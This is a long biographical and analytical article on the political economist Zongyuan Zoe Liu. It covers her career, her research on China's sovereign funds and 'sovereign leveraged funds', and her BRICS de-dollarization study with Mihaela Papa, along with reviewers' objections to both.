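# Zongyuan Zoe Liu: career, books and the widening of their work from Chinese finance to technology

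## Education, research posts and the appointment at the Council on Foreign Relations

Zongyuan Zoe Liu is a political economist who studies how the Chinese state raises and invests money, and what it gains abroad by doing so. She is the Maurice R. Greenberg senior fellow in China studies at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. Her two books are *Can BRICS De-dollarize the Global Financial System?* (2022), written with Mihaela Papa, and *Sovereign Funds* (2023), about the Chinese party-state's investment funds.

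Neither book is about computing, but people now ask Liu about chips and AI because of how Beijing and Washington have come to fight their trade disputes. Liu's *China's Long Economic War* (2025), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, argued that China had dropped its earlier restraint towards the United States and was ready to use its dominance of supply chains as a weapon. China had postponed many of its restrictions after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea in October 2025, but it kept trade barriers and legal tools for later use. A country that bargains this way treats minerals, chips and loans as parts of one strategy, and someone has to explain how the state finances it.

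At the Council on Foreign Relations' (CFR) *Media Briefing* of 25 September 2026 on the Trump–Xi summit in Washington, Liu sat on the panel with Kat Duffy, who directs CFR's LEAD AI, and Chris McGuire, its senior fellow for China and emerging technologies. The experts still divide the work, though, and Liu approaches technology through finance. At CFR's earlier *Media Briefing* on the first day of summit talks in May 2026, the moderator gave the economic results to Liu and technology and AI to McGuire.

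### Reserves, state funds and statecraft

Three concepts run through nearly everything Liu has written.

Foreign exchange reserves are the foreign currency and foreign bonds held by a country's central bank or an agency close to it. They grow when the central bank buys the dollars and euros that exporters and investors bring into the country. The central bank can later sell them to steady its currency or to cover foreign payments in a crisis. They can be hard to count. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Three Questions About China's Hidden Foreign Exchange Assets* (November 2026), Brad Setser, a senior fellow at the Council, pointed to a trillion-dollar gap in the figures for China's purchases of foreign exchange. Setser suspects that the Chinese central bank has masked part of its holdings by lending or swapping foreign currency to domestic financial institutions. The bank denies having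 hidden reserves, and Setser concedes that many in Asia, and some at the International Monetary Fund, believe the bank.

A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund. Such funds typically invest oil income or a budget surplus, as in Abu Dhabi, in shares, property and companies, whereas a cautious reserve manager would stay with government bonds. China's funds do not fit this pattern well, and in her doctoral work Liu coined the term "sovereign leveraged fund" for a state fund built on borrowed or otherwise mobilised money.

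Economic statecraft is a government's use of trade, finance, investment or technology to achieve its foreign policy aims. Examples include an embargo and a cheap loan to a friendly government. Financial statecraft is the part that works through money and markets.

### From Jinan to a doctorate in Washington

According to her 2021 CV, Tufts University's *Zongyuan Zoe Liu*, Liu earned a BA in global history from Shandong Normal University in Jinan, eastern China, in 2009. She studied for a master's degree in international affairs at George Washington University from 2011 to 2013. In September 2013 she entered the doctoral programme at Johns Hopkins University's School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS) in Washington, and she received her PhD in May 2019.

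By then she had already worked for over a year at the Edwin O. Reischauer Center for East Asian Studies, a research centre within SAIS. Liu started there as a master's student in February 2012 and stayed until May 2019, the longest research post on her CV. She managed a team of four researchers and led the research for four book projects. She also did work typical of a think tank, writing briefing memos for government and corporate clients on subjects including sovereign wealth funds, Chinese financial regulation, digital finance and Asian energy markets.

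Kent Calder, the center's director, studies energy and transport links across Asia. Liu translated his book *The New Continentalism* into Chinese, and her own early work covered similar subjects. She gave a conference paper in 2014 on the inland city of Chongqing as a Chinese frontier, and in 2015 published a peer-reviewed article, in Chinese, on the city's part in the revived "Silk Road". The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank to which she contributed as a doctoral candidate, listed her specialities as including cross-border pipelines, railways, highways and airports, as well as energy and finance between the Persian Gulf and East Asia.

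Liu's work on the Gulf seems to have led from pipelines to sovereign wealth funds. Gulf states sell oil to East Asia and invest the proceeds through these funds, so studying the trade soon leads to the investors. Liu spoke on sovereign wealth funds and infrastructure finance in 2015 and on the funds of the Arabian Gulf in 2016. MEI described the dissertation, at that stage, as a study of the rise of sovereign wealth funds in the Asia-Pacific. The finished version, "Sovereign 'Leveraged' Funds and Financial Statecraft: A Comparative Analysis of China and Japan", was narrower and had a thesis in its title. The word "leveraged" first appears among the conference papers in Liu's CV in 2017.

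Calder was one of five scholars on the dissertation committee. Of the others, Erik Jones, a professor of international political economy, directed European and Eurasian studies at SAIS, and David Lampton had directed its China programme. John Lipsky came to the school after a senior career at the IMF, and Patrick Schena is a specialist in sovereign wealth funds at Tufts University. The mix suits a dissertation that had to satisfy both China scholars and people who understand fund balance sheets.

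Liu also learned and taught statistics, which is less common for someone with a history degree. From 2014 to 2016 she was a teaching assistant at SAIS for graduate courses that included advanced, applied and time-series econometrics (the statistical analysis of economic data), international finance and trade. In August 2016 she became an adjunct lecturer there and designed an introductory econometrics course around Stata, a statistics program. She added courses on Asian energy security in 2018 and political risk in Asia in 2019. Her published work relies more on the study of institutions and documents than on regressions, so she probably uses her statistical training mostly to interpret other people's data.

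### Abu Dhabi and Tokyo, 2017

Two short fellowships in 2017 took Liu to the places where she could study state investors close up.

From January to May she was a visiting fellow at the Delma Institute in Abu Dhabi. She studied the emirate's two big state investors, the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority and Mubadala, and its plans to depend less on oil. A third project, on the Chinese state-owned banks then expanding in the United Arab Emirates, led to an August 2019 article on the arrival of China's four largest banks in the Gulf. Abu Dhabi also gave her a typical example of sovereign funds, financed by oil, with which to compare the more unusual Chinese funds.

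From June to September she was in Tokyo at the Institute for International Monetary Affairs, a research body connected with the Bank of Mitsubishi-UFJ. She was assigned to build the institute's first framework for judging the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a development lender China had recently launched, against older development banks. She separately studied how Japan and China manage their foreign exchange reserves, which mattered more for her dissertation. Japan also holds very large reserves but is a US ally with a different political system, so a practice that appears in both countries cannot be due to Communist Party rule alone.

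### Between the doctorate and the think tank

After her PhD, Liu held two postdoctoral posts while working part-time in finance. The first was at the Columbia-Harvard China and the World Program, which brings young scholars of Chinese foreign relations to the two universities. Her CV dates it from September 2019 to June 2020; Tufts University's *Zongyuan Zoe Liu, Postdoctoral Scholar* gives August 2019 to July 2020. She spent the year turning her dissertation into a book. The China and the World Program's *Zongyuan (Zoe) Liu* describes the project as a study of when, why and how China used its reserves to supply capital to several sovereign funds, with Japan as the comparison. The project already connected reserves, sovereign funds and financial statecraft. The central bank accumulates foreign currency, the state moves some of it into a fund, and the fund buys assets abroad that serve the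 state's priorities.

In August 2020 Liu moved to the Fletcher School, the school of international affairs at Tufts, as a postdoctoral scholar in its Center for International Environment and Resource Policy. Although she was a scholar of state funds, energy had been part of her work since the Reischauer years, and she later wrote regularly about energy transition and critical minerals.

In October 2019 Liu became head of editorial content at Global SWF, a firm that sells analysis to sovereign investors. She wrote on commodities, Asian share markets and political risk, and advised clients on strategy and on valuing their performance. In December she joined New York University's Stern School of Business as a non-resident research associate, where she led research on ESG investing, in which investors weigh companies' environmental, social and governance records along with their profits. The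 research included a meta-analysis of more than 2,500 papers on whether such factors affect corporate performance and investment returns.

Over the same period she was working towards the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) qualification for investment analysts. She had passed two of the three exams when she wrote the 2021 CV and held the charter by March 2022. Few scholars of Chinese politics have one. It helps with reading a fund's accounts, which Liu's research depends on.

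Liu next taught courses on the global economy, economic statecraft and Chinese foreign policy at the Washington branch of Texas A&M University's Bush School of Government and Public Service. The post must have been short, because her 2021 CV does not include it and she had left for CFR by February 2022.

Official biographies differ on Liu's rank at the school. CFR gives it as "instructional assistant professor", while *Zongyuan Zoe Liu*, the biography from the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, gives "assistant professor". The longer title is safer, since CFR was already using it within weeks of her leaving the school, and at American universities "instructional" usually marks a job that centres on teaching. The sources also differ on the field of her doctorate. Liu's CV gives international political economy and international finance, while CFR gives international relations.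 The first may well be a specialism within the second.

### The Council on Foreign Relations and Columbia

CFR is a membership organisation and think tank that publishes *Foreign Affairs* and describes itself as independent and nonpartisan. A notice on its experts' articles, such as Torigian's *Political Expert Talks Stakes of Summit Between Trump and Xi* (2026), states that the views are the author's alone and that CFR takes no institutional positions on policy. The opinions Liu publishes there are therefore her own.

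Liu and the trade specialist Inu Manak joined the Council on Foreign Relations in February 2022, according to its announcement of 4 March, *CFR Welcomes New Fellows for International Political Economy and Trade Policy* (2022). Liu started in New York as fellow for international political economy, a title that did not include the word "China". Her stated fields were political economy, financial markets, development finance and emerging markets.

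The China title came with an endowed fellowship, a named post supported by a donor's gift. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Maurice R. Greenberg Chair in China Studies* traces this one to a 1997 grant from the Starr Foundation. Greenberg ran the insurer American International Group until 2005 and had long-standing ties to China. In 1990 Zhu Rongji, then mayor of Shanghai, made him the first chairman of a council of foreign business leaders that advised the city. CFR lists Adam Segal as holder from 2003 to 2016, Ely Ratner in 2017 and 2018, and Liu since 2023. It lists no one between Ratner and Liu.

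Liu had taken up the fellowship by August 2023, when *Zongyuan Zoe Liu*, a biography for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, listed her as a fellow. The USCC's *Dr. Zongyuan Zoe Liu* still listed her as a fellow in June 2024. Columbia University was calling her a senior fellow by 22 July 2025, so she was promoted between those dates.

Columbia used the new title when it announced a second post for Liu in the Institute of Global Politics' *Julian Gewirtz and Zongyuan (Zoe) Liu Join Columbia SIPA's Institute of Global* (2025). The institute, part of Columbia's School of International and Public Affairs, appointed her a part-time senior research scholar so that she could continue at CFR. Gewirtz, a historian who had worked on China policy in the Biden White House, joined full-time. Both had been postdoctoral fellows in the China and the World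 Program, directed by Thomas Christensen. Liu's planned research included an alternative financial system, the financing of industrial policy, and AI Plus, the Chinese government's programme for spreading AI through the economy.

She appears to hold both posts in late 2026. CFR introduced her by the Greenberg title at the September briefing. The most recent dated evidence for the Columbia post is the byline of Liu's *What the Iran War Means for China*, published in *Foreign Affairs* on 30 March 2026, which gives both affiliations. Her standing CFR biography, *Zongyuan Zoe Liu*, also lists the Columbia post, along with an adjunct professorship at Johns Hopkins, where she has taught since 2016. The biography has barely changed since 2023. It includes sovereign wealth funds, critical minerals and climate policy among her subjects, but still does not list chips or AI.

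## Sovereign leveraged funds: from the dissertation to the 2023 book

Liu's interest in the Gulf's oil-financed funds led her to wonder why China, which had no surplus oil income, also had a sovereign fund, the China Investment Corporation (CIC). At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series* event for *Sovereign Funds*, she recalled growing up while China turned from an oil exporter into one of the world's largest commodity importers.

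Liu's dissertation compared China with Japan because Japan's case challenges the usual explanation for China's sovereign funds, which is that China had more foreign exchange reserves than it needed. In the Hoover Institution's *Sovereign Funds* (2024), a recorded talk and discussion, she pointed out that Japan held the world's second-largest reserves, yet its finance ministry rejected the idea of building a sovereign fund from them. Large reserves make such a fund possible, but a government must have another reason to create one. According to Coursalytics' *Zongyuan Liu*, a biography from her time at the Fletcher School, the dissertation focused on the role of crises and shocks in the creation of funds in both countries.

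Although Japan had said no, by 2021 Liu was also drafting a paper on how the Japan Bank for International Cooperation, a state-owned lender, might be turning into a Japanese sovereign leveraged fund. The book, which Liu says is about half of the dissertation, concentrates on China. It describes in detail how China built its funds, but without the Japanese comparison it is harder to judge which cause was decisive.

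### The founding of China Investment Corporation

China's reserves grew fast after the Asian financial crisis of 1997, and most of the money went into US Treasury bonds, which pay low interest. Between 2003 and 2006 Chinese scholars and financiers argued about how much this was costing the country.

CIC came out of that debate. In *China's Current Economy* (2023), her written testimony to the USCC, Liu reports that the Ministry of Finance issued 1.55 trillion yuan of special-purpose bonds in eight batches and used the proceeds to buy $200 billion of reserves from the People's Bank of China, the central bank. The ministry then put those dollars into CIC as capital. The government incorporated the company on 29 September 2007, with the ministry as sole shareholder. The ministry now had a large new debt and a fund of about the same value. Liu calls this "explicit leverage" because the state's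 balance sheet grows on both sides and anyone can find the debt in the accounts.

None of this takes sophisticated finance, but it was politically difficult. Chinese law forbids the central bank to buy government bonds directly or to pay for government spending, so officials had to get the money out of the central bank without rewriting that law. Rival agencies also had to settle who would control the money afterwards.

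The Kuwait Investment Authority, which dates from 1953, was funded with some of Kuwait's oil revenue, so the country didn't have to borrow the capital. If the Kuwaiti and Chinese funds had each started with $200 billion and lost a tenth of it, Kuwait would have $20 billion less in savings. China's finance ministry would have lost the same amount and would still owe its bondholders the full 1.55 trillion yuan.

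CIC's first deals went badly. It bought a stake in the American investment firm Blackstone just before the firm listed its shares in 2007, and later one in the bank Morgan Stanley. The Chinese public criticised it for losing more than $4 billion on the two. Even so, its assets passed $1.35 trillion in 2022, making it the world's largest sovereign fund for a time. That growth is weak evidence of skill in foreign markets. In January 2024 Liu put the total at about $1.1 trillion and said that roughly two-thirds of it was inside China, mostly because CIC had taken over an older fund that owned much of the banking system.

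### Central Huijin and the reserve agency's funds

The older fund was Central Huijin. Around 2000, by some measures, about a fifth of the loans at China's big state banks had gone bad, and the banks were effectively insolvent. The finance ministry could not afford to rescue them, so in 2003 the central bank transferred $66.4 billion of reserves to Huijin, a company it had created for the purpose. Huijin put the money into the banks in return for shares. The arrangement was supposed to be temporary, but Huijin went on to restructure brokerage firms, support state policy banks such as the China Development Bank, and buy shares to steady the stock market in 2015. Liu calls it the "shareholder in chief" of Chinese finance.

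The third group of funds belongs to the State Administration of Foreign Exchange (SAFE), the part of the central bank that manages the reserves. Liu estimates that SAFE's investment companies, many of which do not appear in its annual reports, managed at least $1 trillion in 2019. In *Funding Ambition* (2024), an interview published by the Chinese business school CKGSB, Liu describes where the money goes. SAFE supplied about 65 per cent of the Silk Road Fund's initial capital through Buttonwood, a domestic holding company it owns. The fund invests in the Belt and Road Initiative, Xi Jinping's programme of infrastructure and trade links abroad. SAFE also lends foreign currency through designated banks to Chinese companies that want to buy foreign businesses, and the borrowers Liu has traced mostly sought minerals and other resources.

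Liu says that Huijin and the SAFE funds use "implicit leverage", in which the state exchanges safe assets for risky ones without taking on new debt of its own. No ministry issued bonds to start them. A fund buys shares in a company that has borrowed money. If the company fails, its creditors are paid first and the state may lose its whole stake. In an extract from the book, published in the China newsletter Pekingnology as *Zongyuan Zoe Liu on China's Sovereign Funds*, she writes that implicit and explicit leverage are economically the same and differ only in their accounting and in how much the public knows.

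Secrecy helps shield officials from public criticism. The *Financial Times*, which Liu cites, estimated that SAFE lost about twenty times as much as CIC in the 2008 crisis, yet hardly anyone in China complained. Secrecy also makes China's reserves harder to count. Under the International Monetary Fund's rules, money that moves into riskier or less liquid investments stops counting as reserves. Liu suggested at the Hoover Institution that this may partly explain why the official total stayed near $3.3 trillion while China kept running trade surpluses. Brad Setser has studied a similar puzzle.

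### Whether "leveraged" marks a difference in kind

The word "leveraged" is accurate for CIC, because the finance ministry borrowed the fund's founding capital. Liu's case for implicit leverage is weaker. Norway's oil fund also owns shares in indebted companies and ranks behind their creditors, so by this test almost any fund that buys shares is leveraged. A better argument is that China's central bank bought its dollars with yuan it had issued, which are its liabilities, whereas Kuwait had no matching liability when it sold its oil.

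CIC fits two older definitions of a sovereign wealth fund, neither of which requires oil. Andrew Rozanov, who coined the term in 2005, used it for state-owned pools of assets that were neither traditional public pension funds nor currency reserves. *China's Cash for Power*, a review in City Journal, quotes the US Treasury's 2008 definition, which covers government investment vehicles that use foreign exchange assets and manage them separately from official reserves.

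China is not the only country to have such a fund without oil money. *Capital Choices*, by Juergen Braunstein (University of Michigan Press), compares Singapore with Hong Kong and Kuwait with Qatar. Braunstein explains the different types of fund by relations between state and society in particular sectors, so by his account the source of the money is not the main difference between them. Liu has said that Temasek, a Singaporean state investor, was a model for many of China's funds.

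Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, an oil fund, has also borrowed by issuing green bonds, and Liu takes this as a sign that the Chinese model is spreading. It could equally mean that any state fund can use leverage, in which case Chinese funds differ from oil funds only in degree. In 2013 Xi called for "state-owned capital investment companies" to finance fields such as nuclear power, energy and shipping. Liu stretches her term by describing these companies as sovereign leveraged funds in effect, although they grew out of state industrial enterprises rather than the reserves.

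In the interview *Zoe Liu on sovereign funds*, Christopher Marquis asked Liu why the distinction mattered. She replied that how a fund gets its capital affects how the Party can use it, and also bears on transparency in international finance. This is a good reason to study the funding. When the finance ministry borrows to buy reserves, the central bank loses control of them, and a researcher can look for the conflict that follows. The term "sovereign leveraged fund" is more useful as a guide to such research than as the name of a separate type of fund.

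### What the funds buy, from tyres to chips

The Silk Road Fund's part in the purchase of Pirelli, the Italian tyre maker, shows how the whole chain works. SAFE supplied most of the fund's starting capital from the reserves. In 2015 the fund agreed to take 25 per cent of the holding company through which ChemChina, a state chemical company, was buying Pirelli in a deal worth $7.7 billion. State banks also lent ChemChina money. ChemChina gained the technology for premium tyres, and Pirelli gained better access to the Chinese car market. Liu adds that Pirelli's chief executive and other business leaders later lobbied the Italian government for friendlier relations with China. She suggests only that this may have influenced Italy's decision to join the Belt and Road Initiative in 2019. By 2023 Italy had moved to stop ChemChina from taking control of Pirelli and was considering leaving the initiative.

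CIC's foreign investments brought it contacts as well as assets. Its managers told Liu that the Blackstone deal gave CIC, then new and thinly staffed, access to people who knew how to invest $200 billion. CIC later also invested through joint funds. One of these, a partnership with Goldman Sachs, bought Boyd, a Californian maker of rubber seals, after Goldman persuaded the US committee that screens foreign investments to approve the deal. Goldman argued that it managed the money and that CIC had no influence over the investment.

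Harvard University Press advertised the book as showing how the funds channel state money into semiconductors, financial technology and AI. Liu's public evidence is stronger for chips than for AI. In a talk at the Hoover Institution, she said CIC had led the investment in China's first semiconductor fund, which she dated to 2013, and listed the chipmaker SMIC among the companies in the chip supply chain that had received investment. She also said CIC money had helped the online retailer Alibaba reach its 2014 share listing and the ride-hailing company Didi beat Uber in China. She gave no amounts, so her claims do not show how much the companies depended on the state.

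Liu's comments on AI have mostly been about the future. At the book launch, she said that Western governments would no longer let Chinese state funds buy into AI or quantum computing, and that export controls had ended China's relatively cheap access to advanced technology. CIC had by then dissolved its subsidiary for direct investment abroad. In the CKGSB interview, she said she expected the funds to shift to financing chips, AI and quantum computing in China.

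The sovereign funds may not be the main source of money for Chinese AI start-ups, however. Liu says they generally avoid companies at the earliest stage. She told the Hoover audience that she had not seen CIC's direct-investment arm invest directly in any Chinese venture capital fund, though it had invested alongside some. A full account of state money in AI would also have to include the "guidance funds" of central, provincial and city governments, which combine public and private money for a chosen industry. Liu put the number of these funds at 12,000 or more.

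### The evidence and its critics

*Sovereign Funds* won the 2024 PROSE Award for business, finance and management, a scholarly publishing prize (Association of American Publishers, *PROSE 2024 Finalists and Category Winners*, 2024). Liu had studied annual reports, balance sheets and regulatory filings, and interviewed officials, central bankers and fund managers. A casual reader could miss who the buyer was in some filings, such as Blackstone's, which listed CIC's stake under the name "Beijing Wonderful Investment".

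Reviewers admired this work. Andreas Fuchs, reviewing *Sovereign Funds* for *The China Quarterly*, counted 105 interviews and said they increased confidence in the analysis. Eyck Freymann, who studies geopolitics at the Hoover Institution, told Liu that nobody could get such interviews in Beijing any more. The *New York Journal of Books* reviewer accepted the book's argument almost entirely and drew from it a warning about American leadership in finance.

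Fuchs still had a serious objection. Liu's motto is "follow the money, find the politics", and he thought she had followed the money but often lacked direct evidence of the politics. A company that wants profit and a government with a long-term industrial policy may buy the same mine. Fuchs wanted more cases like Costa Rica, where SAFE bought $300 million of government bonds in 2008 as part of a deal in which the country switched diplomatic recognition from Taipei to Beijing.

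Liu had partly explained the shortage of such cases in her testimony, some months before the review appeared. She argued that after the press exposed the Costa Rican deal, the funds arranged their business so that they could plausibly deny any strategic purpose. That may well be true, but it makes her claim hard to test, because a lack of evidence would fit it as well as evidence would. Her claim has stronger support when officials state the purpose themselves. In 2019 Li Hongyan, a director at SAFE, wrote that the new funds and policy banks used China's reserves to support its national strategies, including the Belt and Road.

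Liu also sees evidence of politics in CIC's returns. Its managers told her they wanted to maximise profit, yet the foreign portfolio rarely beat the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and was at best average among sovereign funds, so she concludes that they must have had other aims. The index is a harsh standard for a fund that also holds bonds and property, which makes the comparison with other funds more informative. Even so, poor returns could come from patronage, corruption or bad managers, as the historian Glenn Tiffert suggested at the Hoover Institution. Liu conceded that she had spent little time on corruption in the book.

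### Central direction or common ownership

In the title of a 2017 conference paper, Liu asked whether China's funds were "Orchestrated Financial Statecraft, or Fragmented Competition?" Her later answer includes elements of both. She said in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Zongyuan Zoe Liu* (2023) that Beijing created most of the funds for domestic reasons and without an explicit plan to project power abroad.

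The agencies then fought over them. CIC's first board members came from the finance ministry, the central bank, SAFE, the commerce ministry, the securities regulator and the social security fund, and none had much experience managing investments. Finance ministry veterans dominated. When CIC took over Huijin in 2007, the central bank publicly lost its hold on the big state banks. SAFE responded to its new rival by investing more aggressively. A single planner probably would not have designed the system this way.

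The Party chooses the people at the top of both institutions, and Liu finds that they have always been loyal officials with long political careers. Lower levels have some freedom. She said at Hoover that CIC's direct-investment arm could choose its own projects within guidelines from the board. This arrangement gives Beijing a way to set priorities and punish disobedience, but it does not prove that anyone in the leadership ordered a particular purchase.

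The Party directed the funds more tightly under Xi. Since 2013 it has used reserves to create several funds with openly political tasks. The clearest case is the Silk Road Fund, which Xi announced himself. Freymann saw the 2013 change of chairman at CIC as the moment when Xi took over, and asked why Chinese investment abroad had fallen after 2017. Liu pointed to Beijing's new limits on outward investment and to anger in Germany after Midea, a Chinese appliance maker, bought the robotics company Kuka. Midea was not a sovereign fund, but its purchase made Europeans suspicious of Chinese buyers in general.

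Her evidence shows that central authorities directed the Belt and Road funds and Huijin's domestic rescues. For much of CIC's foreign portfolio, it shows state ownership and Party appointments, but the strategic motive behind individual deals remains an inference.

Reviewers also disagreed about whether Western governments should copy the model. Fuchs thought the book could serve as a playbook for governments that wanted to. The City Journal reviewer was doubtful, because state-run ventures tend to attract lobbying and take excessive risks. Liu told Marquis that private investors alone could not meet every industrial goal, and that European governments wanted their own funds to keep strategic companies out of unwelcome hands. Her argument is about whether such funds are needed, and CIC's middling returns lend some support to doubts about how well they perform. In her testimony she asked Congress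 for something more modest, which was for American and European regulators to trace the money behind foreign bids to its ultimate owner and to share lists of the investors they would refuse and those they would approve in advance.

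## The BRICS study with Mihaela Papa and the later work on the dollar

Liu's book on the dollar came out of her postdoctoral position at Tufts. Her co-author Mihaela Papa, also at Tufts, had long studied BRICS, the group formed by Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. In 2013 Papa and another colleague had found that the members shared complaints about the dollar but did not agree on a remedy. According to the Wilson Center, Liu's paper on BRICS and "collective de-dollarization statecraft" won a 2021 best-paper award from the western branch of the International Studies Association. Cambridge University Press published the short book open access in February 2022. The Minerva Initiative, a US Defense Department social science programme, supported the work.

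De-dollarization means reducing the use of the US dollar in payments, lending, reserves and pricing. Liu and Papa asked whether a group of rising powers could do this together, not whether China's currency, the renminbi or yuan, would replace the dollar.

### Why governments want to avoid the dollar

Sanctions are the most urgent reason. Most dollar payments pass through American banks at some point, so the US government can block them. In 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, the United States put sanctions on seven Russian banks. Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments for the banks' customers, and about 500,000 cards stopped working.

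Currency risk matters even to countries on good terms with Washington. Liu and Papa cite figures showing that India paid for 86 per cent of its imports in dollars, although only 5 per cent came from the United States. When the dollar rises against the rupee, Indian companies pay more for most of their imports.

Leaving the dollar has serious drawbacks, though. A company that wants to pay in another currency has to find a seller who will take it, and the seller then needs something to spend it on. Companies outside the dollar system also find it harder to borrow, and in a crisis their governments may lose access to emergency dollars from the US Federal Reserve. Anything that weakens the dollar also reduces the value of the savings of countries with large dollar reserves. Vladimir Putin said that Russia had not wanted to give up the dollar but had been forced to.

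### The "Pathways to De-dollarization" framework

Liu and Papa expect a coalition against the dollar to form when countries dislike the existing system and a crisis or a threat of sanctions makes the matter urgent. The members must also have enough political and economic weight to act. To separate leaders from followers, Liu and Papa compared what each country's officials said with what its government did. Russia was the loudest advocate. China spoke more mildly of "diversifying" the system but had far greater means to change it. Brazil, India and South Africa followed, mainly to reduce their currency risk.

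The framework divides such countries' options into two strategies. "Go it alone" means creating new institutions and markets that do not depend on the dollar. "Reform the status quo" means reducing the dollar's role within existing ones, for example by changing the mix of currencies in a central bank's reserves. Liu and Papa expected countries under threat of sanctions to concentrate on going it alone and the others to start with reform.

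They then rated each initiative for coalition strength, which rises with the number of participants, from a single country to all five members and outsiders, and for effectiveness. An initiative counts as highly effective if it creates a new institution, market or payment system that can work without the dollar. This definition partly determines the results, since new projects rank above reforms whether or not anyone uses them. For example, a payment system that five governments have only agreed to plan can outrank a change in reserves that has already moved billions of dollars.

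The study covers 2009, the year of the group's first summit, to 2021. Its main method is process tracing, or reconstructing a sequence of events to find out what led to what. Liu and Papa read summit declarations, speeches and bank reports, and interviewed current and former officials, central bankers and financial professionals. They added market data, including figures from SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. These methods are good for finding out what governments wanted, but less useful for measuring how much of any fall in dollar use was due to BRICS.

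### Building outside the dollar system

The New Development Bank, which the five countries set up in 2014, is the most substantial "go it alone" case. It was meant to lend in its members' own currencies, so that a South African borrower with income in rand would not owe dollars. By the end of 2019 the bank had approved $14.9 billion of loans, 27 per cent of them in members' currencies. Liu and Papa point out that this was a higher share than at other large development banks. But about two-thirds of the lending was in dollars, and the local-currency loans were all in renminbi or rand. The bank's president wanted half of its projects to have local-currency finance. The bank planned to sell rupee bonds in 2017 but postponed the sale when demand fell.

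BRICS Pay was more ambitious and much less advanced. It was supposed to link the members' national card systems through a phone app, so that a Russian could pay a Chinese shop without converting money into dollars. A pilot began in South Africa in April 2019, and in 2020 Russia proposed opening a commercial version to countries outside the group. Liu and Papa describe the system as still under development and give no figures for its use. The group's proposed digital currency was at an even earlier stage, with research agreements in place but no currency issued.

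### Changing the system from inside

The Contingent Reserve Arrangement, also from 2014, shows how dependent a BRICS institution could be on the dollar and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The members promised one another emergency support in dollars from a pool of $100 billion. Each could draw 30 per cent of its allowance on demand, but needed an arrangement with the IMF to get the rest.

Russia went much further on its own. Between March and May 2018 its holdings of US Treasury securities fell from $96.1 billion to $14.9 billion. By June 2020 its central bank held slightly more gold than dollar assets. Russian exporters had also moved to the euro, which by the end of 2020 accounted for more than 83 per cent of payments for Russian exports to China.

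Russia invaded Ukraine in the month the book appeared, and Western governments froze an estimated $300 billion to $350 billion of Russia's reserves. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), most of the frozen assets were in euros and over $65 billion were in dollars. The book had treated Russia's sale of dollar assets as a defence against American sanctions, but holding euros gave Russia little protection once Europe joined the sanctions.

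### What the authors found, and the objections

Liu and Papa conclude that BRICS has created critical infrastructure for a possible non-dollar financial system. But they also say that the members cannot yet break with the dollar, that their projects are too small, and that no other currency is likely to replace the dollar soon. Their currency-trading data support this caution. The renminbi was on one side of 0.1 per cent of trades by value in 2004 and 4.3 per cent in 2019, while the dollar's share rose from 88.0 to 88.3 per cent.

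In places they go further and suggest that a BRICS system could in time protect its users completely from sanctions and from the exchange risk of using the dollar. The claim about sanctions seems too strong, because the United States can also punish a foreign bank for serving sanctioned customers, whatever currency they use. Dropping the dollar would not end exchange risk either, since an Indian company paying in renminbi would still lose money if the rupee fell against the renminbi.

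Liu and Papa answer the objection that the five countries want different things by arguing that members can cooperate for different reasons. India is a rival of China and a partner of the United States, and in 2009 it kept its distance from a Chinese and Russian proposal for a new global reserve currency. Yet the share of its trade with Russia settled in local currencies rose from 6 per cent in 2013 to 30 per cent in 2019. Their argument is fair for trade between two countries but less convincing for a common payment system or currency, which needs agreement from the whole group.

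China's capital controls are a harder problem, because they restrict the movement of money across its borders. A foreigner who earns renminbi cannot be sure of investing it freely or taking it out of the country. Liu and Papa accept that the renminbi cannot become a dominant currency under these rules, but answer that BRICS is trying to reduce its dependence on the dollar, which does not require a single currency to replace it.

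Few people use the new systems. Liu and Papa expect change to come through many small steps, with national payment networks linking up later. This could happen, but they set no date or volume by which to judge whether their prediction has failed.

### China's aims, from the 2022 book to the 2025 paper

Liu later returned to the subject as a fellow of the Wilson Center, with a project called "Debunk the Myth". She wanted to separate three ideas that are easy to confuse: wider use of the renminbi, less use of the dollar, and protection from sanctions. For instance, a Russian exporter who switches from dollars to euros reduces use of the dollar but does not increase use of the renminbi.

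Her account of China's intentions seems to have become more careful too. In September 2022 *Foreign Policy* published her article "China Is Quietly Trying to Dethrone the Dollar", though an editor may have written the headline. But in *China's De-dollarisation Initiatives*, a paper for Italy's Istituto Affari Internazionali, Liu (2025) wrote that there was no evidence of such a plan. She described China's immediate aim as being able to trade if the West cut it off from the dollar, as it might in a conflict over Taiwan.

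The paper sets out three lines of Chinese policy, starting with financial cooperation outside the West. China's central bank has signed swap agreements with dozens of other central banks, which let them obtain renminbi in exchange for their own currencies. Liu's table for the end of 2024 shows about $26 billion in reported use against combined ceilings of about $570 billion, although Chinese state media present the agreements as a sign of the renminbi's progress. Argentina and Turkey, which both have a history of dollar shortages, account for more than half of the reported use. The eurozone, Britain and Japan had none.

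China has also built its own payment channels, including the Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS), which opened in 2015 and lets foreign banks settle renminbi payments inside China. CIPS had 43 direct participants at the end of 2020 and 176 by July 2025. A bank executive in Hong Kong told Liu that it would need more than 1,000 to make a real difference. CIPS still uses SWIFT's standards to connect with banks elsewhere, and large Chinese banks do not want to risk American penalties by using it for forbidden business. The founder of a payment company told her that some small banks in Heilongjiang, on the Russian border, had used CIPS to handle payments for sanctioned Russians. Higher authorities quickly ordered them to stop because Beijing was not willing to take the risk.

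A more experimental channel, mBridge, uses digital currencies issued by central banks. In a six-week trial in 2022, twenty banks made 164 transactions worth just over $22 million. The Bank for International Settlements, which had helped develop mBridge, left in October 2024 amid concerns that it could help countries evade sanctions. Chinese banks carried on with the project, and in April 2025 a payment for imported soybeans was worth 200 million digital renminbi.

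The third policy is to price more commodities in renminbi. China is the largest buyer of many raw materials, yet about 90 per cent of global commodity pricing is in dollars. China launched renminbi futures for oil in 2018 and for copper in 2020. Chinese economists have complained for years that their country pays too much because it does not set prices. Liu repeats an estimate that puts the extra cost of Middle Eastern oil in 2008 at $3.9 billion, but the tonnage and the premium per ton given with it multiply to only about $76 million.

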